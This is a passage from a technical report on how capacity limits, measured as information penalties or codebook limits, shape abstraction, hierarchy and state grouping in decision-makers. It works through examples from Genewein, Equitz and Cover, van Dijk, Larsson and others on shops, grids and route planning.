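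Loosening the limit also doesn't always move the agent from coarse actions to finer ones. Caplin and colleagues give the example of a consumer who can choose a safe option worth 5.5 or one of five risky options, each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. When the price of information is 30, the consumer always chooses the safe option. When it falls to 20, the consumer sometimes chooses the risky options too. At 2, the consumer never chooses the safe option, but at 1 the consumer sometimes chooses it again.

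When the penalty on information is high, the consumer takes the safe option because it requires learning nothing about the others. When the penalty is low, the consumer takes it after learning that all five risky options are probably worthless, which is true one time in 32. At intermediate penalties, the consumer learns enough to pick a risky option but cannot identify those rare cases. An action that seems to mark a coarse level of abstraction can therefore reappear at a fine one.

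### States with nothing in common

If one removes the six bestsellers from the regular shop and keeps the 16 specific items, all the levels disappear. The shop then becomes a larger version of the earlier example with four states, each with its own best action. With N equally likely states of this kind, and a utility of 1 for the right action, the agent picks that action with probability

exp β / (exp β + N − 1)

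Each wrong action has probability 1 / (exp β + N − 1), which is lower than the right action's probability for any β above zero, so no two states get the same policy. With 16 states, the agent chooses the right action 15 per cent of the time at β = 1, 57 per cent at β = 3 and 91 per cent at β = 5.

States can even resemble one another without forming groups. Suppose the shop has no bestsellers, but any item meant for another purchase in the customer's category earns 2.2. At β = 1.3, the customer gets the ideal item 43 per cent of the time, another item from the right category 46 per cent, and an unsuitable item 11 per cent. Anyone looking at the sales records would see the categories, but the shop would still recommend a laptop sleeve more often to laptop buyers than to monitor buyers, so it would not be treating them alike. In the original shop, the categories are exact because a single recommendation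 suits all their members equally well.

Differences in how likely states are can lead an agent to group some of them, even when the utilities alone would not. Caplin and colleagues consider ten options, exactly one of which is good and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The first option is the most likely to be good, and each of the rest is 0.8 times as likely as the one before. When each unit of information subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, the agent only ever chooses among the first three options. If the good option is one of the other seven, those three all earn 0, so the agent behaves the same way whichever of the seven it is.

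Here the capacity limit has merged seven states into one group. As the limit loosens, the states leave the group, starting with the most likely. All they have in common is that they are too rare to be worth telling apart. The group is more like a "miscellaneous" folder than a category such as fruit, because knowing that a state belongs to it doesn't tell the agent what to do.

A codebook limit would still force the agent to group states here, but the groups would be arbitrary. If the agent has four symbols for 16 equally likely states that have nothing in common, it can attach one action to each symbol and be right in one state per group, for an average utility of 0.25. All of the about 172 million groupings that use all four symbols give this same average.

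Genewein and colleagues write that their shop's levels emerge from the interaction between agent and environment "described by the utility function". The utilities, the available actions and the frequency of the states determine which levels can ever be worth using, and β determines which of these the agent uses. The levels also nest neatly, but the shop's catalogue was already nested. A capacity limit can explain why an agent works with "fruit" instead of "grapes" on a given occasion, but the structure of the task has to explain why "fruit" is a useful group at all.

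## When levels nest and when layered decision systems pay

The shop's levels nest because its catalogue is nested. The temperature sensor described earlier had no catalogue, and its best three bins did not nest inside its best two. A smaller example shows how much error such a mismatch can add. Suppose the numbers 1 to 6 are equally likely, and an agent with a codebook limit must answer each number with the average of that number's group. The error is the squared distance between the number and the answer.

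| Number of groups | Grouping | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two, the best possible | 123 / 456 | 0.667 |
| Two, the best obtainable by merging the best three | 12 / 3456 | 0.917 |
| Three, the best possible | 12 / 34 / 56 | 0.250 |
| Three, the best obtainable by splitting the best two | 1 / 23 / 456 | 0.417 |

The best division into two groups separates states 3 and 4, but the best division into three puts them together. An agent that starts with the best two groups and can only split them therefore can't reach the best three, and its error is two-thirds larger than necessary. An agent that starts with the best three and can only merge them does badly with two groups.

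Researchers who study clustering call this loss the price of hierarchy. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) defines it by comparing each grouping in a nested sequence with the best grouping of the same size and taking the worst ratio. The price for a dataset is the lowest value of this worst ratio that any nested sequence can achieve. For the squared errors above, it is 1.375, which the agent gets by keeping the best three groups and accepting an error of 0.917 with two. *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering* (Arutyunova and Röglin, 2022) shows that the highest price over all datasets is exactly 4 when groupings are judged by the largest radius of any group, and about 5.83 when they are judged by the largest diameter. By these measures, some nested sequence always stays within those factors of the best grouping at every size, but for some datasets every nested sequence is several times worse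 than the best grouping at some size.

An agent that uses only one level at a time has no reason to accept this loss. It might have a reason if it had to build each level from the previous one.

### Refining a description without waste

In *Successive Refinement of Information*, Equitz and Cover (1991) asked when a rough description can be refined into a more precise one without extra length. A sender first describes some data as briefly as a given level of error allows, then later sends an addendum that lowers the error. Refinement succeeds if the two messages together are no longer than the shortest single message that achieves the lower error.

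In the terms of decision-making, let A₁ be the agent's action under a tight limit and A₂ its action under a looser one. Equitz and Cover proved that refinement is possible exactly when the two optimal policies fit into a chain:

W → A₂ → A₁

In such a chain, one can produce A₁ from A₂ alone, perhaps with added randomness, without looking at the world state again. For hard groups, this is the same as nesting. The group 34 does not nest inside 123 or 456, so someone who knows only that a number is in 34 cannot tell which of the other two groups it belongs to. The chain condition also applies to blurred policies, which have no sharp groups to nest.

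The regular shop with 16 purchases meets the condition. At β ≈ 0.97, where it switches from super-category to category bestsellers, the finer policy recommends the right category 73.7 per cent of the time and the other category in the same super-category 8.8 per cent of the time. Its recommendations therefore fall in the right super-category 82.5 per cent of the time, which exactly matches the coarser policy's accuracy at the same β. The same match occurs at the switch to specific items. When the two policies are taken from β values further apart, the coarser policy is equivalent to grouping the finer policy's recommendations and adding random errors.

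But policies can refine one another perfectly without containing any groups. Equitz and Cover showed that refinement always works when every error is equally bad. Every error is equally bad in the shop without bestsellers, yet no two purchases there ever get the same policy. An agent's ability to sharpen its behaviour without unlearning anything is therefore not evidence that it has levels of abstraction.

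Whether refinement works can also depend on whether the limit is on the number of cells or on the information rate. Equitz and Cover consider a normally distributed quantity with squared error. If the agent sorts one value at a time into a fixed number of cells, the best four cells refine the best two, but the best eight don't refine the best four. Above zero, the four cells have one boundary, at about 0.98, while the eight have boundaries at 0.50, 1.05 and 1.75. If the agent instead encodes long runs of values together, so that only the information rate matters, refinement works at every rate.

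Counting bits doesn't always cure it. In Equitz and Cover's counterexample there are three states in a row, numbered 1 to 3, three actions with the same numbers, and a loss equal to the distance between state and action. The middle state is rare. If it comes up 10 per cent of the time, the entry test described earlier gives this sequence as the limit loosens:

- Up to β ≈ 0.20 the agent always takes the middle action.
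- From there to β ≈ 0.26 it uses all three.
- From there to β ≈ 2.04 it uses only the outer two.
- Above that it uses all three again.

At β = 0.23, where the capacity limit is tighter, the agent takes the middle action 44 per cent of the time in the middle state and 38 per cent of the time in the others. An observer who sees the middle action should therefore raise the probability of the middle state from 10 to about 11.5 per cent. At β = 1 the agent never takes the middle action, and in the middle state it takes each outer action half the time. Its actions depend much more on the state overall, but they no longer provide any information about whether the state is the middle one. An observer therefore cannot recover the tighter agent's faint distinction from the looser agent's behaviour.

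Refinement can fail more drastically when the levels serve different purposes. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) considers a source with two independent parts, where the first level should capture one part and the second level the other. The shortest description of the first part contains no information about the second, so the second level gains nothing by refining it.

### How much refinement loses

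In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) ask how much of an agent's existing representation remains useful when its capacity grows. The agent has compressed a source X into a representation T₁ that is as informative as possible about some relevant variable. With more capacity, it can form a finer representation, T₂, for the same purpose, and may or may not be able to reuse T₁. They introduce the problem by comparing it to school courses, which often teach a simplification that is sensible for pupils who will stop there but that those who continue have to unlearn.

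They prove that nothing need be lost in three cases: when the source and the relevant variable are jointly normal, when the relevant variable is a fixed function of the source, and when both have only two values. For other cases they offer a geometric test. Each symbol in a representation gives a probability distribution over the source. If the finer representation refines the coarser one, each coarse symbol's distribution must be a mixture of the fine symbols' distributions. The converse holds under a mild extra condition. The three-state example fails this test because both outer actions give the middle state a probability of 10 per cent, so no mixture of them can give it the required 11.5 per cent.

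Charvin and colleagues applied the test to randomly generated problems in which the source and the relevant variable each had three values. Exact refinement usually failed while the finer representation used only two symbols. It often became possible some way past the point where a third symbol appeared, because three symbols allow many more mixtures than two.

A yes-or-no test treats a tiny violation like a large one, so they also measured the size of the loss. Their measure takes

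I(X;T₁|T₂)

which is the information about the source that the coarse representation provides to someone who already has the fine one. The two representations could be correlated with each other in many ways, and the measure uses the way that makes this quantity smallest. Charvin and colleagues call the result unique information, and they divide it by all the information that the two representations hold about the source. In a typical problem, the worst loss over all pairs of capacities was around 1 per cent. It never exceeded 5.4 per cent, even in problems with up to 20 source values.

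That is low, which suggests that an agent seldom loses much information by building each representation on the one before. However, the problems were small and random, and Charvin and colleagues have no general bound. Their representations were also soft, whereas hard groups can lose more. By the same measure, the best division of the numbers 1 to 6 into two hard groups and the best division into three together lose 0.33 of 1.92 bits, or 17 per cent. Hard groups can't overlap, so a misplaced boundary loses more information.

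If one representation refines another, a classical theorem on comparing sources of evidence implies that the finer one is at least as good for every possible task, including tasks that neither was designed for.

### Perception that keeps what action can use

For layered decision systems, Genewein and colleagues studied two ways of connecting a pair of stages. In the serial arrangement, a perceptual stage turns the world state W into an internal symbol X, and an action stage that sees only X chooses the action. Each stage has its own price, and the system maximises

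E[U(W,A)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A)

where E[U(W,A)] is the average utility. The solution has a familiar form at both stages. The action stage works out how likely each world state is given the symbol, averages the utilities accordingly, and reweights its default actions as a single-stage agent would. The perceptual stage does the same with symbols:

p(x|w) = p(x) exp(βF(w,x)) / Z(w), with β = β₁

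F(w,x) = Σ p(a|x) U(w,a) − (1/β₂) D(p(a|x)‖p(a))

F(w,x) is the payoff the action stage will get in state w if it receives symbol x, minus a penalty for the information it uses. A symbol's value depends only on what the action stage can do with it, so the formula includes no separate reward for representing the world accurately.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that meets other animals of nine different sizes. Three of the sizes belong to insects, three to rodents and three to large cats. The animal can wait in ambush, sneak up or flee, and it also has some hunting patterns that suit particular prey. Sneaking up works better on insects, which hear poorly, and an ambush works better on rodents. Fleeing is the only sensible response to a large cat.

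With ample capacity at both stages, perception tells individual insects apart but groups all rodents together and all cats together. Distinguishing these five classes takes 2.1 bits if all nine sizes are equally common, which agrees with the roughly 2 bits in the simulation. Genewein and colleagues gave another animal a noisy size sensor with the same information rate. That animal earned less because it used part of its capacity to tell cats apart.

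They then raised the penalty on information processing at the action stage tenfold. Under this penalty, the animal stopped hunting insects and rodents differently, and its perception stopped distinguishing them, which left two classes, predator and prey. The animal with the noisy sensor received about as much reward, but it processed perceptual detail that it never used. When they instead put a high penalty on perception and kept the penalty on the action stage low, the same two classes appeared, but the animal with the noisy sensor received less reward because it sometimes confused prey with predators.

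The example shows that a limit at one stage can remove categories from another. If a researcher found that an animal didn't distinguish insects from rodents, they couldn't infer that its senses were poor, because the limit might be in its range of actions.

It is a weak argument for layering, though. Any information the action depends on must pass through both stages, so I(W;X) and I(X;A) must each be at least as large as I(W;A). The animal has to process the same information twice. An agent that could choose actions directly from the state would do better without the middle stage, if it could process each bit with the same effort as either stage. Serial layers explain what perception should keep, given that an animal has to perceive before it acts, and they produce one set of categories at a time.

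### A first stage that narrows the choice

In the parallel arrangement, the second stage also sees the world state. The first stage selects a symbol x, which Genewein and colleagues call a model, and each model supplies its own default policy p(a|x). The second stage starts from that default and adjusts it to the state. The system maximises

E[U(W,A)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(W;A|X)

The last term is the information about the state that the second stage adds beyond what the choice of model already provides. Switching from one model's default to another's counts as using no capacity, as if the defaults were already computed and stored.

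Their medical example has three diseases, one of the heart and two of the lung, each with two types. A treatment for the exact type works best, and a general treatment for the disease works less well. An automatic system makes a first diagnosis with three possible results, and a specialist then takes further measurements if the budget allows.

When the budget is small and all six types are equally common, the automatic system identifies the disease. The general treatment for heart disease is the least effective of the three, so all further measurements are used to find out which type heart patients have. Lung patients get the general treatment for their disease. When heart disease is more common, the automatic system distinguishes the two types of heart disease itself and puts all lung patients into one group. The specialist for that group then finds out which lung disease a patient has.

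Neither set of first-stage groups refines the other, because one splits the lung patients and the other splits the heart patients. The diseases and treatments stayed the same, but changing how common the diseases are changed the upper level.

A second version of the example, with a large budget, shows how layering itself can help. To give each of the six types its own treatment, the system has to process log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Suppose that one large processor can do this, with each bit reducing utility by 0.1 units (β = 10), and that smaller processors reduce utility by a third less per bit (β = 15) but can carry at most 1.58 bits, enough to tell three things apart. One small processor isn't enough, but two in layers are, because the first can identify the disease with 1.58 bits and the second can identify the type with 1 more. The patients get the same treatments as before, and the utility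 lost to processing falls from about 0.26 to 0.17.

All of this saving comes from the assumption that small processors are cheaper per bit. A large processor at the lower price would have done equally well by itself. That follows from the way information adds up:

I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) = I(W;X,A) ≥ I(W;A)

Two stages together never process less information than a single stage that behaves in the same way. If the first stage uses fewer resources per bit, the system does best to choose the action there, leaving the second stage with nothing to do. If the second stage uses fewer, the first can send the same symbol every time, so that the second stage alone determines the action. If both use the same amount per bit, splitting the work between them saves no resources.

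This is why Genewein and colleagues need the upper stage to have both a lower penalty per bit than the second stage and too few symbols. When they gave it six symbols instead of three and changed nothing else, the upper stage did all the information processing and the second stage did none.

In the simulation, the two stages penalized information almost equally, with β at 15 for the upper stage and 14.999 for the lower. The difference only determines which stage the system uses first. The second stage stays in use because the designer capped the number of symbols in one component's codebook. A penalty on information alone, however large, never produces this kind of hierarchy.

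Genewein and colleagues think the conditions may often hold in practice, because hardware that processes information efficiently tends to be expensive to build and therefore scarce. They leave open whether there are other reasons for layers.

The simulations also may not find the best solution. Genewein and colleagues have no convergence proof for two stages, as there is for one, and their results sometimes depended on the starting point. When the second stage penalized information processing slightly less than the first, their algorithm kept both in use, although the best solution was to use only the second. Simulations can therefore show a division of labour that the theory rules out, so the argument from adding up information is more reliable evidence than the plotted solutions.

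### Systems of many limited agents

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* extends the model to longer chains of decisions and gives every agent its own capacity limit. Some agents only choose which agent handles a case, while others choose the final action.

The main example is a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subcategories of four kinds. The ideal answer earns 1, another answer from the same subcategory earns 0.85, an answer from the right topic but the wrong subcategory earns 0.7, and an answer from another topic earns nothing. Always giving the ideal answer requires about 4.6 bits, which exceeds every agent's capacity.

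A strict hierarchy of ten agents does well when the first can process 1.6 bits and the others 0.1 bits each. The first agent identifies the topic, one of three agents at the second level picks the subcategory, and one of six at the bottom gives the answer. Each bottom-level agent specialises in four answers.

The ranking changes when the first agent has 1 bit and the second has 0.5. One bit isn't enough to tell three topics apart reliably, and the agents below can't correct for a call sent to the wrong branch. A design in which two selectors hear the call in parallel and jointly route it to one of eight operators then does better. So the best organisation doesn't always copy the task's tree, even when that tree is perfectly regular.

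The same study compared all designs with up to three steps and ten agents on twelve kinds of task and 148 sets of limits. The design with two selectors won most often. The best six designs all widened towards the final step, and their ranking closely followed how specialised the final agents were. The study measures specialisation as

1 − H(p) / log N

where p is an agent's default policy and N is the number of actions available. An agent with no preference scores 0, and one that always does the same thing scores 1. An operator who chooses evenly among four of the call centre's 24 answers scores 0.56.

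These results are better evidence for hierarchy than the two-stage medical system, since the broad pattern held over many tasks and limits. But capacity in these systems is split into small amounts that the agents can't pool. One agent with 4.6 bits would answer every call correctly and need no manager, and when one agent had more capacity than the rest, letting it do everything alone was often among the better designs. Hierarchy is favoured here because capacity is divided among agents, rather than because it is scarce. This describes a company or a set of neurons fairly well, but it describes one person's thinking only to the extent that the parts of a mind are separate.

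### Bits and search steps

Splitting a decision into stages does not reduce the total effort when effort is measured in bits. Gottwald and Braun proved that, among the effort measures they study, those that add up exactly over stages are all proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another measure they study averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts one. Under that measure, picking one of eight equally likely options takes 7 units of effort in a single step, but only 3 in total over three steps that each halve the options. In bits, the effort is 3 either way.

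Search effort behaves like the squared ratio. An agent that draws samples needs eight draws on average to find the one right option among eight. If it narrows the options by half three times instead, it needs two draws on average each time, or six in all. The gap widens quickly with the number of options. Equitz and Cover note that a two-stage code for normally distributed data can require exponentially fewer comparisons to find a description than a one-stage code. A 20-bit description split evenly between the two stages takes 2,048 comparisons instead of about a million, with no loss of accuracy.

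The shortcut works for this code because normally distributed data are refinable, which means the best rough description is also the right place to start looking for the best precise one. With the numbers 1 to 6, a search that first chose between 123 and 456 could never arrive at the group 34. In a larger problem of the same kind, such a search would be quicker, but the groups it found would be worse than the best ones. An agent that is short of time may well accept worse groups for a faster search. Its groups would then nest because nested groups are quick to search, not because of a limit on how much its actions can depend on the state.

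## Grouping states when decisions unfold over time

Each agent so far has faced a single decision. Even the call centre, which handles a call in several steps, ends with one answer and one payoff. A traveller makes a series of decisions, and each turning she takes determines which turnings she meets next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process. The agent is in a world state w, takes an action a, moves to a new state w′ with probability P(w′|w,a), and earns a reward R(w,a,w′). These probabilities don't depend on earlier history. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay.

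The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there. The Bellman equation defines it through the values of the states that come next:

V(w) = max over a of Σ P(w′|w,a) [R(w,a,w′) + γV(w′)]

### Paying for information at every step

Rubin, Shamir and Tishby added a penalty on information to each step of this process. In 2017 Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, set out the resulting equation and applied it to route planning. It replaces V with F, the value that remains after the agent has paid for information:

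F(w) = max over p(a|w) of Σ p(a|w) [Q(w,a) − (1/β) ln (p(a|w)/p₀(a))]

Q(w,a) = Σ P(w′|w,a) [R(w,a,w′) + γF(w′)]

As before, the logarithm is the penalty for departing from the default p₀(a). Q(w,a) replaces the utility U(w,a), and the best policy again reweights the default, now by exp(βQ). The designer no longer supplies this utility directly, because Q contains F, which already subtracts the penalties for all later decisions. An action can therefore be unattractive because it leads to states where later decisions require a lot of information.

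Suppose a traveller chooses between two rooms. In the first, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, while in the second, both earn 0.7. The default is an even coin toss. An unlimited agent values the rooms at 1 and 0.7, but at β = 1 the first room is worth only ln((e + 1)/2), or 0.62, so the traveller leans towards the second. The preference reverses at β ≈ 1.80, as it did for the two-task agent, although the traveller is choosing which decisions to face rather than how to act.

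This affects the default too. In the one-step model, how often each state occurs is fixed, whereas here it depends partly on the policy. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of handling this. Rubin, Shamir and Tishby use a fixed default that gives every action the same probability. With four directions of travel, choosing one direction with certainty then takes 2 bits, even if the goal always lies to the north or east and a default split evenly between those two would need only 1 bit. Larsson and his co-authors optimise the default, but for a fixed distribution over states, which may include states the agent rarely visits. Archer and colleagues weight each state by how often the agent is there before it reaches its goal.

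Tishby and Polani's earlier measure, "information-to-go", also counts the information that the environment processes to determine the next state. Archer and colleagues leave this information out because the decision-maker doesn't have to process it. Counting it favours short trips, so the agent keeps heading for its goal even under a tight limit.

None of these agents has a memory, so each must take in information about its state again at every step. In his thesis *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, supervised by Daniel Polani, Van Dijk (2013) gave an agent a memory that didn't count toward its information use, in a world where the routes follow repeating patterns of action. Without memory, the agent needed 0.875 bits of information about its state per step. Two memory states reduced this to 0.7 bits and four to 0.23, because the agent could record what to do next and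 rarely had to check where it was.

### Same action, different future

An agent that already has a good policy can treat two states alike if they share a best action, but an agent that is still planning often can't. Suppose a visitor can leave a hall by either of two staircases, one leading to a reward of 10 and the other to a reward of 2, and the best action on both is to climb. Merging the staircases doesn't hurt a visitor who is already on one of them. But a visitor in the hall who plans with the merged description sees two ways to reach "the stairs", worth 6 on average, and has no reason to prefer either. If she picks at random, she gets 4 less on average than if she had taken the better staircase.

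Merging states can also make later choices worse. Suppose the staircases lead to landings that look the same, and the right way to turn at the top depends on which staircase she climbed. If she remembers only "the stairs", she has to guess. The agent in the information-constrained Bellman equation doesn't have this problem because it has access to the full state at every step. The penalty makes its actions less specific but doesn't make it forget. An observer who finds groups in its behaviour therefore can't assume that the agent could plan with those groups.

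Bisimulation is a condition under which merging states does neither kind of harm. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Because this definition depends on the groups themselves, one finds them by repeated splitting. One starts with all states in a single group, splits it wherever rewards differ, then keeps splitting any group whose members reach the current groups with different probabilities under the same action, until nothing changes. An agent that plans with the final groups loses no value.

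The condition is very strict. On a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in the centre, where the agent can move in four directions and every step carries the same penalty, no two cells are bisimilar, because each has its own set of shortest routes. A related notion, the homomorphism, lets actions swap labels, so a cell to the left of the goal can match its mirror image on the right. That reduces the 25 cells to six groups. Yet an agent that already knows what to do needs only four groups outside the goal, one for each direction of travel.

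Approximate bisimulation tolerates small mismatches. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent plans with a model that averages over the states in each group. For any action, let merged states differ by at most ε in expected reward, and let at most a share δ of the probability of reaching the various groups differ between them. The model's error about a single step is then at most ε + γδ/(1 − γ), since 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any future can be worth. Errors accumulate over time, which brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate its own plan by this amount and underrate the best plan by as much, so

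loss ≤ 2[ε + γδ/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and mismatches of 1 per cent in both rewards and transitions, the bound on the loss is 8, out of a maximum possible total of 20. The reward mismatch contributes 0.4 and the transition mismatch 7.6, so grouping states by immediate payoff controls only the smaller part. This is the worst case, and many problems will lose much less, but a grouping that looks harmless at each step can still lead to poor plans.

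Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, prove a guarantee for coarser models, in which one abstract move can stand for many ordinary steps. In one of their examples, an agent crossing a region reaches the next one in 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.57 from the first entrance and 0.34 from the second, so no single number describes the crossing well. Their abstract model can depend on the region the agent came from, which helps when the entrances lead from different regions.

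For each abstract move, they require a way of crossing the region that nearly matches the model's promises from every entrance. The shortfall may be at most e₁ in reward and e₂ in reaching each neighbouring region. If the model also never underestimates what is possible, the agent loses at most

e₁/(1 − γ)² + e₂N/[(1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)]

where N is the number of regions and γ′ is the abstract model's discount factor. Exact bisimulation and homomorphism are special cases in which both tolerances, and hence the loss, are zero. The number of original states doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee covers even infinite worlds. But it can be very weak. With three regions, both discount factors at 0.95 and e₂ = 0.01, the second term alone permits a loss of 240, when no policy can earn more than 20. Cipollone and colleagues note that useful tolerances have to shrink along with 1 − γ.

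They take the grouping as given and leave learning one from experience to other work. Neither bisimulation nor their bound accounts for the resources an agent uses to get and process information. Both can be used to tell which groups are safe to plan with, but not whether a limited agent would form them.

### Habits and rooms

Van Dijk studied an agent that has to reach different goals at different times. It moves north, south, east or west through rooms connected by doorways, with a penalty of 1 for each step, and any cell is equally likely to be the goal. In this report's terms, the goal is part of the world state, because the best action depends on it. Identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, but the agent needs an average of only 1.06 bits about it at each step to act optimally.

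Van Dijk minimised this goal information without allowing any loss of performance, so the minimisation affected only the choice between equally short routes. This was enough to produce what he calls ritualised behaviour, in which the agent preferred the route that it would also take for many other goals. Its paths formed a lattice of lines running through the doorways, whereas an agent that chose among the optimal moves with equal probability showed no such pattern.

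He also tracked when the agent needed new information about the goal. This need peaked at doorways, which researchers often designate as subgoals by hand. At a doorway, the agent could drop "the goal is through this door" and had to take in "the goal is in that corner". The need also peaked where the lines between doorways crossed, but there the agent could drop little of the information it already had.

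To obtain groups, van Dijk imposed a codebook limit, which made the agent compress the goal into one of K symbols while keeping as much of the information relevant to its actions as possible. In a world with six rooms, each goal ended up with a single symbol. Goals with the same symbol formed connected patches, and their edges tended to fall at doorways. With six symbols, the patches matched the rooms especially well. He calls such groupings "natural abstractions".

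He designed the world with rooms, but the objective did not refer to them, so the match is a real result. His evidence about the right number of groups is weaker. He scored each number of symbols, K, by how much of their capacity the grouping used, and the score peaked at four, six and nine in regular worlds with four, six and nine rooms. But when every goal has exactly one symbol, this score is the entropy of the symbols divided by log K, which is highest when the groups are equally large, and rooms of equal size provide such groups. In an asymmetrical world with six rooms, the score peaked at seven because splitting the largest room made the groups more even. The differences between scores are also small, and van Dijk plots them on a scale from 0.97 to 1.

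The groups also depended on what the information was used for. In a second experiment, van Dijk required the symbols to preserve whatever made knowing the agent's position most useful. In the nine-room world, the groups then crossed the walls and divided the map into broad directions around its centre. He attributes this to the actions he had supplied. Knowing that a goal lies to the north-east is useful to an agent that moves north and east, and a different set of moves would probably produce different groups. The same kind of world can therefore be grouped by room or by compass direction, and neither grouping is a finer version of the other.

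### Maps with several resolutions

Larsson and colleagues (2017) studied levels of abstraction directly. A simulated robot crosses a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding obstacles. It can also switch to a coarse map, on which each 2 × 2 block is a single state, and switch back. The penalty for each move is 0.55 on the fine map and 0.15 on the coarse one. The penalty for switching is about 2 from the fine map to the coarse one and 1 in the other direction.

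With ample capacity the robot stays on the fine map throughout. As β falls it begins to plan on the coarse map, and it takes the same action in many different states. The value it obtains depends heavily on whether it can optimise its default:

| β | Value with an optimised default | Value with a fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.22 | −4.22 |
| 5 | −4.27 | −4.35 |
| 0.5 | −4.33 | −7.39 |
| 0.05 | −10.5 | −11 |

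At β = 0.5, the tighter limit lowers the value by 0.11 with a good default and by 3.17 with the fixed one. General habits can therefore replace much of the robot's attention to the particular state, until the limit becomes so tight that the robot does badly with either default.

Larsson and colleagues write that the abstractions "arise intrinsically" from limited resources, unlike those in earlier work on route planning. The uniform behaviour and the decision to use the coarse map do arise this way, but the designers supplied the coarse map itself, the switching actions and the lower penalty for coarse moves. Even without any limit on information, the penalties nearly determine whether the robot uses the coarse map. Leaving aside obstacles, slips and discounting, six fine moves incur a total penalty of 3.3, the same as switching up, making two coarse moves and switching down again. The coarse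 route is less attractive mainly because switching down puts the robot in one of four cells at random.

Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, let the optimisation decide where a map should be fine and where it should be coarse. They start with a quadtree, in which a square divides into four smaller squares, each of these into four more, and so on down to single cells. The designer also specifies a relevant feature, such as whether a cell contains an obstacle. The method then picks the map that minimises

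I(X;T) − βI(Y;T)

where X is the exact cell, T is the square that represents it on the map, and Y is the relevant feature. As β rises, squares split at sharp transitions, and the map keeps detail where it says most about the feature.

Unlike the best groupings of the numbers 1 to 6, these maps always nest, because raising β only adds splits and the quadtree fixes where every split can go. But a level of a ready-made hierarchy may never be worth using, as in the shop with eight purchases. A 4 × 4 chessboard with colour as the relevant feature is another example. Lower scores are better, and leaving the whole board as one square scores 0. Dividing it into quarters takes 2 bits and gives no information about colour, since each quarter is half black and half white, so it scores 2. Dividing it into single cells takes 4 bits and reveals the colour, which is 1 bit, so it scores 4 − β. The map therefore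 jumps from one square to sixteen cells at β = 4, and the middle level is never the best.

A greedy search that evaluated each split on its own would never divide this board, because the first split has no immediate benefit. Larsson and colleagues' method works upwards from the smallest squares, so it includes the gains from later splits.

The chessboard also illustrates their main theorem that, for such maps, setting a trade-off weight β is generally not equivalent to imposing a hard requirement. Suppose a map must preserve at least half a bit about colour. The shortest one splits the board into quarters and then splits two of the quarters into cells, which takes 3 bits. No value of β selects this map, because either the single square or the full set of cells always scores better. An agent could reach the points in between by mixing two policies, but two maps can't be mixed in this way.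 In a test on a 128 × 128 map, the two methods agreed at only one of the settings that Larsson and colleagues report, the one that required the map to preserve nothing. So a level of detail that suits a robot with a firm requirement may never appear if the designer only varies β.

### When a detour saves information

Archer and colleagues measured the distance to a goal as the expected number of steps plus 1/β times the information that the agent uses on the way. In a 5 × 5 grid with four directions of travel, the centre and a corner are four steps apart, but a nearly unlimited agent needs 5.42 bits to get from the corner to the centre and only 1.42 bits to go the other way. Heading for a corner takes less information because it involves just two directions and the walls stop the agent from overshooting.

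They then computed these distances between all pairs of cells in an 11 × 11 grid with eight directions and mapped them. At β = 100 the map looked like the original grid. At β = 0.1 the corners, which are the farthest apart in steps, had moved close together, as if someone had wrapped the grid around a ball. Corners also became useful waypoints: in a 7 × 7 grid at β = 0.07, one trip was about 19 per cent shorter by this measure if the agent went to a corner before its goal. Walkers in poor visibility do something similar when they aim well to one side of their destination, meet a fence, and follow it the rest of the way.

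The designers didn't tell the agent to use corners, but they did decide that bumping into a wall uses up one step and leaves the agent where it was. An agent can therefore move carelessly and still be guided by the walls. Archer and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty for bumping would move the corners farther apart instead of closer together.

In their most extreme example, β = 0.01 and an agent in a corner of the 7 × 7 grid wants to reach the next cell along the edge, one step away. Information is penalised so heavily that the agent behaves almost identically everywhere, and its usual actions keep it bumping into the walls. It makes the correct move about 1.6 per cent of the time. The trip scores 73.9 on their measure, where lower is better, and most of that is wasted time. If the agent instead aims first for the cell diagonally next to the corner and then switches to a second policy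 for the goal, the two parts total 10.92, which is 85 per cent less.

An ordinary distance can't behave like this, since a route through an intermediate point is never shorter than the shortest direct route. It happens here because each policy has its own default, and the calculation adds nothing for switching between policies or keeping track of which one is in force. Archer and colleagues acknowledge the omission and think that adding a suitable term would restore the usual rule, but they leave its exact form to future work. In this example, the detour saves about 63 units, and at β = 0.01 each unit of information adds 100. If the calculation included even one bit at that rate for recording which policy the agent was following, the detour would no longer be worth taking.

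## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

The planners described so far knew from the start what every action does and what reward it earns. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn this by trial and error. It might favor coarse groups of states because it lacks the capacity to use everything it knows, or because it has too little experience to know much.

Researchers often reward reinforcement learning agents directly for compressing what they know, which makes the results hard to interpret. The theory also represents a capacity limit as a penalty on information, so a penalty in the training objective doesn't by itself show whether the agent has a real limit. If the agent could have used the extra information freely without the penalty, a good result is evidence that compact descriptions are useful, but not that capacity limits produce them.

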